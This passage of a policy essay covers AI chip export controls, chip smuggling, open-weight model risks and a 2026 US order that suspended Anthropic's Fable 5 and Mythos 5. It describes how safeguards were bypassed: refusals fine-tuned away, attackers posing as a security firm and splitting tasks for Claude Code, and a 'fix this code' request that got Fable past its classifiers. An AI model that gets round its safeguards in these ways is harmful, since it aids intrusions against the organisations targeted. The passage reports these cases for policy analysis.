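If China won't slow down voluntarily, the United States can try to slow it by restricting its access to computing power. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, using machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Two Korean companies and one American company make almost all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

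This resembles the bottleneck in enriching uranium, but AI chips are commercial products that Nvidia sells by the million through resellers in many countries. They also go out of date within a few years, so a country that gets one large shipment will soon need another.

### The controls and their reversals

The American government has changed its mind about how much to withhold:

| Date | Change |
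|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nvidia's best AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment need a licence for China |
| October 2023 | The rules are widened to cover the A800 and H800, chips Nvidia had modified to stay just inside the first limits |
| December 2024 | New controls cover the fast memory used in AI chips |
| January 2025 | A new rule limits chip exports to most of the world and controls the weights of the largest closed models; the Trump administration drops it in May |
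| April 2025 | The H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China after 2023, needs a licence |
| July–August 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the H200, and the Commerce Department agrees to consider them case by case |

The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, so the last change reversed much of the policy. China was still cut off from the most advanced chips in October 2026, according to KSL.

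Chinese officials did not welcome every relaxation of US export controls. In 2025 they urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, which US rules had allowed Chinese companies to buy until that April. Beijing was apparently willing to give up some computing power in the short term to create demand for Chinese chips.

### Smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales, so the estimate relies on court records, news reports and traders' claims.

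Even the central figure of 140,000 smuggled chips would be a serious leak. If they were all H100s, the model Nvidia's American customers were using, they would have nearly as much processing power as the roughly one million H20s that analysts expected Nvidia to sell legally in China that year.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. Buyers paid about 50% more than Americans did for similar equipment, a far smaller premium than the young men in Chicago paid for their pistols.

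In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without smuggling them, by renting computers in foreign data centres. And TSMC made processor parts for a company that concealed that the real customer was Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these parts.

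### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed close to OpenAI's best public model, and DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on only 2,048 chips. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed, but the chips were H800s, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Financial Times later reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

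The size of training runs is better evidence. The largest Chinese runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. Epoch estimated that xAI, Musk's company, used roughly twenty times as much for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Twenty months later, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached even 10²⁶. Part of the gap is due to Chinese companies having less money to spend, but Liang's complaint suggests that the export controls also contributed.

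Chinese developers nevertheless trail American ones by much less in model performance than in computing power. They have found efficient designs and learned from each other's published work and from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material. If their progress depends heavily on this kind of copying, a slowdown in the United States would slow Chinese developers too, though by less, and the claim "If we slow down, China will not" would be only partly true.

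### Time bought and substitutes

Amodei argued for the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He said that developers spend the savings from an efficient method on training a larger model, so they still want as many chips as they can get. He expected the most advanced systems to need millions of chips, which smugglers could not easily supply. China's own production was far below that level. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

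Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but there is evidence for his claim about competitors. According to 24 Chasa's *„Алибаба“ обучава новия си ИИ модел Qwen с разработени от компанията чипове*, Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and it plans to mass-produce two further designs in 2027.

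Both readings can be correct, for different years. A Chinese company that can't buy the best Nvidia chips has less computing power today and a stronger reason to pay for a local replacement. But Beijing was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry long before October 2022, so the controls probably sped up that effort more than they caused it. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that the controls "may buy time and complicate an adversary's path to the frontier" but can no longer determine who leads in AI. That seems right, and the extra time is useful to a government that wants to test its most dangerous models before releasing them.

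Chips could also help with verification. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips in large data centres should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check the copies against the developer's account of the training. The scheme depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. A data centre with 140,000 smuggled H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

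## Open-weight AI models and who uses them

Controls on AI chips take effect before a developer trains a model. Once the developer has published the weights, people can copy the model as easily as they copied PGP in the 1990s, and nobody can recall the copies. Open-weight models are therefore the part of the AI debate closest to encryption. The one large difference is that a cipher mostly protects its user, whereas a model that can find a way into a computer network can help its user defend the network or break into it.

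The bad actors in this case are criminals, hackers who work for governments, and anyone who might want help with a biological weapon. The defenders are mainly security teams and researchers.

### What a developer publishes

An open-weight release includes the model's parameters but not the training data and code that would come with a fully open-source release, as the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains.

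The largest models need expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a common level, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, and the whole model should be in fast memory while it runs. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of this memory, so K3 needs two servers. They would cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy, or about $48 an hour to rent at $3 for each of the 16 chips, a typical price in 2025. Many useful models are far smaller. OpenAI said in 2025 that the smaller of its two open-weight gpt-oss models could run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

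Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. Someone with the weights can train it further on examples in which it complies, so that it refuses less but keeps its knowledge. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the safeguards easily.

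Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. They sometimes can, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 when they used OpenAI's customisation service to undo many of GPT-3.5's refusals with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can inspect the examples customers upload, close their accounts and change the service for everyone, none of which it could do for a model on a server it doesn't control.

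### From Howard's essay to the export rule of 2025

Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023 in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards and licensing for powerful models. He compared a model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can design so that it can never be used for harm. He argued that a government that wanted to prevent all misuse would therefore have to keep the full model from the public and let people use only a restricted service. Howard estimated that training a rival model would cost about $100 million, which he thought any large company and most governments could afford.

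Howard also thought that limits on computing power would fail, because gamers owned more of it than AI developers did and could pool their machines over the internet. Pooling has not yet produced a leading model. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters over the internet in 2024, and Kimi K3 has 280 times as many. Howard proposed instead to regulate risky uses and protect dangerous equipment, such as benchtop DNA printers. The American government adopted a rule on those machines in November 2026.

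The first big legislative fight was over California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage, and be able to shut a model down. Early drafts alarmed developers of open models, who could not shut down other people's copies. The legislature limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but a developer could still have been liable if someone cheaply retrained its model and caused a disaster.

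Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill. Opponents, including the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, argued that this liability would stop companies from publishing weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for something risky.

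In 2024 Meta, a Californian company, made one of the best open models in the world. Regulating Meta would have affected a leading supplier, so the claim that bad actors could simply go elsewhere was weaker then than it is now. Hedlin writes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Meta released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. It did so without any law like SB 1047.

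Just Security suggests that the backlash against SB 1047 also influenced the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025. The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In a leaked draft, officials warned that such models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction (Transformer, *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know*). But the final rule exempted any model whose developer published its weights. The Commerce Department explained that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*).

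The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one. *The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that such provisions made the rule largely symbolic. But they also added a test of whether foreigners could already get an equivalent product, which the old munitions law on encryption lacked. The exemption for published weights is harder to defend if the danger was as serious as the draft claimed. It made sense only while published models stayed well below the threshold, and none was known to have reached it. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect.

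### The dispute in 2026

In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Within a day of its release, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models for building web pages. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The security columnist Tom Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, the blacklist that the Commerce Department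 had used against NSO.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. It accepts that developers lose control of the weights they release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" because attackers already use advanced AI. It adds that a few closed models would be single points of failure, open to theft or misuse, and that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in open models.

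Hugging Face provided a good example of the defensive case that same month. After closed models' safety filters hindered its analysis of an attack on its systems, it used a Chinese open model instead, according to Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them.

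The signatories had commercial reasons too. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes the strategy of making one product cheap to sell more of another. But ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* notes that the list soon grew to 77 names, including OpenAI and Google, which earn money from closed models. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

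In a reply published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. Reports had suggested that officials might forbid American companies to use Chinese open models. Amodei thought this ban would do nothing about misuse "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His argument is the same as the slogan's, though Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from the ban.

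Unlike the letter, he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to buy, while protecting people from it would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admitted that the tests would have to be global and include China.

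Neither view is right for every field. A software company that learns of a flaw can send out a repair within days, so giving many people a tool for finding flaws may well help defenders on balance. Nobody can update the human immune system that way. The letter's comparison with open-source software is also imperfect, because programmers can read source code to see what it does, but they can learn little about what a model will do by reading the billions of numbers that make it up.

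### Proposals in Congress and the reach of American tests

Banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would be expensive for them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reviews a report on these models that Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China released in November 2026. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) as Chinese ones. In August, open-weight models, mostly Chinese, received 60% of the tokens that American users sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. The company behind the Cursor programming tool built its own model on one of Moonshot's. Uren found the report vague about the security risks of such models but liked its proposal that the United States develop better open models of its own. The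 report also recommended chip controls and measures against distillation.

A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have banned imports of Chinese AI, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill, which critics said could make downloading DeepSeek a crime, did not pass. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade. Congress would give the leading American developers the antitrust exemption they want for cooperating against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open models on a schedule, after independent tests.

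American officials can already test Chinese open models, because they can download them like anyone else. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported that a DeepSeek model had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it examined. But the centre tested the model after its release, and it cannot make a Chinese developer wait for its approval.

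The Tech Policy Press article calls for the government's risk reviews to cover open models and for a ban on those that fail. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". Peng is right about models that are already public. A review could still help if it warned defenders what a model can do or stopped an American developer from publishing a model more dangerous than those criminals already have.

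### How far open models lag behind

How long defenders have before a dangerous skill becomes freely available depends on the diffusion lag, the time open models take to match closed ones. The research group Epoch AI put this lag at about four months in June 2026, and it had held steady through the first half of the year, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Epoch measures the lag on a single index that combines scores from many tests. If a closed model first reaches a certain score in January and an open model matches it in May, the lag at that score is four months.

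The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, Hedlin reports. Withers (2024) warned in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag, but it seems to have shrunk. Later in 2024, Epoch found lags of 5 to 22 months across several tests, although it used a different method then.

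These estimates of the lag could be too low. Developers can train models to do well on well-known tests, which makes an open model look closer to the best models than it is. An average also hides large differences between skills. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 at building web pages about a month after Fable 5 came out, but it may not have been as good at finding security flaws. A company may also use a closed model internally for months before anyone outside can measure it, so the true lag behind that model is longer.

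The lag between closed and open models only protects people who finish their repairs before it ends. Suppose a software company needs two months to find and fix its flaws with the help of a new closed model, and a hospital then takes four months to install the updates. A seven-month lag gives the hospital enough time, but a four-month lag leaves it exposed for two months. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. If the British estimate holds for Mythos, open models should have caught up with its April skills between August and November.

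Four months would be much less useful against a new virus. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was the fastest vaccine programme in history.

### What hackers use

CrowdStrike, a security company and one of the July letter's first signatories, reported in October on a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. The group used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, starting on 17 October, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, American defence companies and telephone companies. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important moments, and the agents planned and carried out the rest with a tool called ARTEX. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used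 a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

At nine organisations, CrowdStrike confirmed what the intruders did after breaking in. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets were compromised, a number that includes cases where it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of that increase may be because investigators knew what to look for.

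TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has also found Chinese state hackers using DeepSeek. The hackers choose it because it is fairly capable, cheap to run and has weak safeguards, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 had not seen an attack that used Kimi K3, which it thinks hackers find too expensive. So the models hackers use may be more than Epoch's four months behind the frontier, but they are still good enough for hackers to break into foreign ministries with them.

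The cost matters because agents read a lot of text. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of 30 cents per million tokens, that would cost $420. With a model 30 times as expensive, it would cost $12,600. A government can afford either, but the difference would matter to a small-time criminal.

Hackers also use closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told the model that they worked for a security company and split the attack into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The company noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, closing the accounts as it found them and telling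 the victims and the authorities.

Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent the break-ins, but because the company hosts its model, it could see what the hackers were doing, stop them and warn their targets. DeepSeek's developers could do none of this for a copy running on someone else's server. Companies that host models don't always notice misuse, though. NDTV describes a small company that consulted ChatGPT while attacking a Western think tank. Researchers learned of it from screenshots on a public shared drive, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew. TeamT5 also found a group that had used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's network.

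TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Chinese hackers would like to use Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get past. Safeguards on hosted models evidently slow attackers down, and many use weaker models instead. For these groups, the slogan's second premise holds if "the technology" means an AI that can help with hacking, but it is less true if it means the best such AI.

### The marginal-risk test

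Criminals' use of open models doesn't by itself show how much harm the models add. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to find out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that most studies of open models' dangers had not compared them with existing tools such as search engines. Their test has six steps, which apply to Vapor Panda's campaign as follows:

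1. **Name the threat.** A government's hackers use agents to break into many organisations at once.
2. **Measure the risk without open models.** The same group has been attacking governments and think tanks since 2021, by other means.
3. **List the existing defences.** Organisations can update their servers, change old keys and watch for intruders. Many don't. The agents got into a Greek government body with keys that had probably not changed since 2022.
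4. **Find what open models add.** Hackers working by hand issue up to 40 commands an hour, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques themselves were familiar.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** CrowdStrike's advice is mostly ordinary good practice, but defenders now have less time to follow it.
6. **State what remains uncertain.** It is unclear how many of these organisations the group would have attacked anyway, or whether it ran DeepSeek on its own computers.

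AI agents clearly made the intrusions much faster. CrowdStrike concludes that they allow "small teams to quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously", as quoted in the National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. Open weights contributed less to that speed. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own hosted service, it did not need the weights. Open weights matter most to attackers whom a hosting company would otherwise catch and cut off.

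When developers apply the test to one release at a time, it can miss risk that builds up across releases. Before publishing its larger gpt-oss model in 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible. The company found that this version was weaker than its closed model o3 and, in biology, only slightly better than existing open models. That is a reasonable argument for one release. But if each of ten new models adds 5% to what an attacker can do, the total increase is 63%, even though no single release looks dangerous. A regulator therefore also has to compare today's models with those of a few years ago.

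### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can make a published model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of some. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well as the others on general tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Refusals learned late in training usually disappear after much less further training.

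A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance from a search engine. The filtered models were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger one may be able to infer what the filter removed. Filtering would keep some useful knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, but the researchers could get it from a hosted model that checks its users' identity, much as a smallpox researcher can order DNA after answering a supplier's questions.

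In his statement, Amodei calls another approach, modular training, promising. In a related experiment in December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues trained a small model so that most of its biology knowledge was concentrated in particular parameters, which they then deleted.

Filtering training data is harder in computer security than in biology. Information about enhancing a virus appears in fairly few documents, but hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot and Tencent trained models with less hacking material. Independent tests of those models would be valuable because the filtering is difficult and hackers can study an open model for as long as they like.

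### Where a rule could still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The earliest chokepoint is the computing power used for training. American chip controls already limit this, and they affect future models without requiring anyone to track down copies of models already released.

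In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than learning the same skills from scratch. Amodei says this has brought Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, open models would fall further behind too if distillation were stopped. In April 2026 a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distillation on an industrial scale, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*.

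Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, which is a form of distillation. This rule has the problem the slogan describes, since it restrains an honest American start-up but not a company with thousands of false accounts. Hosts can look for such accounts and check large customers' identities, but customers can still pass on the answers they receive as ordinary text. The July letter asks the government to punish only unlawful copying and not to restrict distillation itself, because developers also use it legitimately to improve their own models. That distinction is sound in principle, but a host will often find it hard to tell whether a customer is copying unlawfully.

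No one can stop an open model from spreading once it is published. Withdrawing it has no practical effect because copies remain online, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that a risk assessment should determine how open each release is. But for most of the leading open models, the Chinese government would have to enforce this. CNAS notes that China's commerce ministry met leading developers in July to discuss limits on foreign access, including a possible ban on public release. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described October's draft export rules as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. American officials might achieve more by persuading China to test models before release than by imposing any rule on American users.

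*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Enforcing a ban on possession would mean searching private computers for files. A rule for companies that host the models would be easier to enforce. Few people own the servers that a model like Kimi K3 needs, so most of its users rely on a company to run it. The Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer Chinese models this way. A government could require these companies to watch for attacks and check the customers who use the most capable models, as Anthropic does for its own models.

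Such a rule would not affect hosts in China, or hackers with enough money to rent bare servers and install the weights themselves. It would also miss every model that fits on a laptop, and those models keep improving. But it could stop some newcomers without taking open models from the companies that use them lawfully. R Street asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines "who can use it easily". In Chicago's gun market and in 1990s browsers, how easily people could get the technology greatly affected how many used it.

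## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every customer within five hours of receiving a letter from the US government. It could do this because both models were hosted, so customers had never had copies. Nobody can take back an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. The bad actors in this case were hostile states and criminals who might use the models to break into computers. The defenders were security teams that use such models to find and fix software flaws.

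### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and separate programs called classifiers blocked any request that looked like hacking, along with many harmless requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to some members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had started in April so that selected organisations could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

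That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable's safeguards. The model refused to review some code for security problems, but when they asked it to fix the code, it identified flaws and in one case wrote a demonstration of how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the matter to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

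Officials spent the early part of Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. At 1 p.m. they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it cut off all of them by about 10 p.m.

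Dario Amodei realised that the order meant taking the models offline and phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night. Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

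### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called the jailbreak a grave flaw that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to repair the model or withdraw it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

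An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. By this reasoning, a small gap in Fable's safeguards is more serious than the same gap in a weaker product because the underlying model is more capable. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It said Amazon's technique had got some of those requests past the classifiers but had not given access to the model's dangerous abilities.

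Anthropic's account fits the published evidence better, though the company had a lot of money at stake and supplied much of that evidence itself. But the Amazon report may not have been the government's only reason. Glasswing began with 12 partners and soon added about 40 more. The administration then approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

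If the membership list was the main worry, banning every foreign national was an odd response. A source close to Anthropic said the government had asked the company weeks earlier to cut off a telecommunications firm, and it had quickly complied.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Sharing it with a French engineer on a work visa in California therefore counts as an export to France, although sharing it with a permanent resident does not. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody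 had applied export controls to an AI model before.

Anthropic probably exports nothing when someone in Paris asks Fable a question and receives an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the model's parameters or source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

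The government could argue that access might amount to releasing the technology slowly, because foreign developers could distil the model. But the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though skilled programmers can work backwards from them to the source code. A better argument is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, because export law covers information needed to develop controlled items, including hacking tools. However, the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer.

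The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter's restrictions applied to people from every country. The department would have had a stronger legal basis for restricting only the models' parameters. Because the parameters never leave Anthropic's servers, that restriction would have affected the company's foreign employees but not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein notes that it might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

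The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. It argued, among other things, that the model and its answers are informational material, much as Daniel Bernstein had argued that his cipher was speech. The government avoided a final ruling in Bernstein's case by relaxing the rules, and it may avoid one here in the same way.

### "Fix this code" and the slogan

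Alex Stamos's open letter had more than 40 signatures two days after the order and nearly 150 two days later. Katie Moussouris, who had helped to repair the 2013 rules on hacking tools and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, signed it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security, she argued that the researchers had asked for what defenders ask for every day, a fix and a test to confirm that it works. She concluded that the order harmed defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers".

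Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that criminals don't care what they are allowed to export. That is true, but the order applied to Anthropic, so criminals also could not use Fable 5 after 10 p.m. on 12 June. The argument therefore depends on attackers having had something just as good.

Several weaker models also had the abilities described in Amazon's report. When Anthropic later gave them the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

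Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, although the signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at this. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview, the April version, turned known crashes in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, managed two. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) cautions that the test left out some of Firefox's defences and that nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it. But *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) mentions that Mythos was also the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

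In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos himself said that Fable could write a proof of concept, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete attack without human help. The letter was therefore right about Fable but much less convincing about Mythos, and the order covered both. An attacker who had gained access to Mythos 5 would have lost something valuable under the order. The reports that officials feared a China-linked group might gain access rest on anonymous sources.

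### Who lost access, and the evidence of harm

The typical security team lost little from the order. It had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, and the safeguards blocked so much security work that people in the field joked about them at the launch. Anthropic's other models stayed online, including those that could do the tasks Amazon had given Fable.

The roughly 200 members of Glasswing had more to lose. According to SC Media, Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, criticised the open letter and noted that Glasswing was so exclusive that most defenders would still be unable to use Mythos if the government lifted the order. The members seem to have kept Mythos Preview, though, since Anthropic said the order affected only its two newest models. Members outside the United States waited longest for Mythos 5. On 30 June, four days after the first American organisations regained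 access, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners.

CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, concluded that the order hurt defenders, but actual cases are hard to find. Anthropic's account, published the day the controls ended, mentions disruption to customers but no break-in that the models would have prevented. Such harm could easily go unnoticed, because a company that finds a flaw in July instead of June won't know what it missed unless someone used the flaw in between.

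Even losing all AI help for 18 days would have used up only about 15% of defenders' four-month lead over open models, and they lost much less than that. There is also little sign that the order had a benefit, since no public evidence shows that anyone was using either model for attacks when the two went offline.

### What the government got in return

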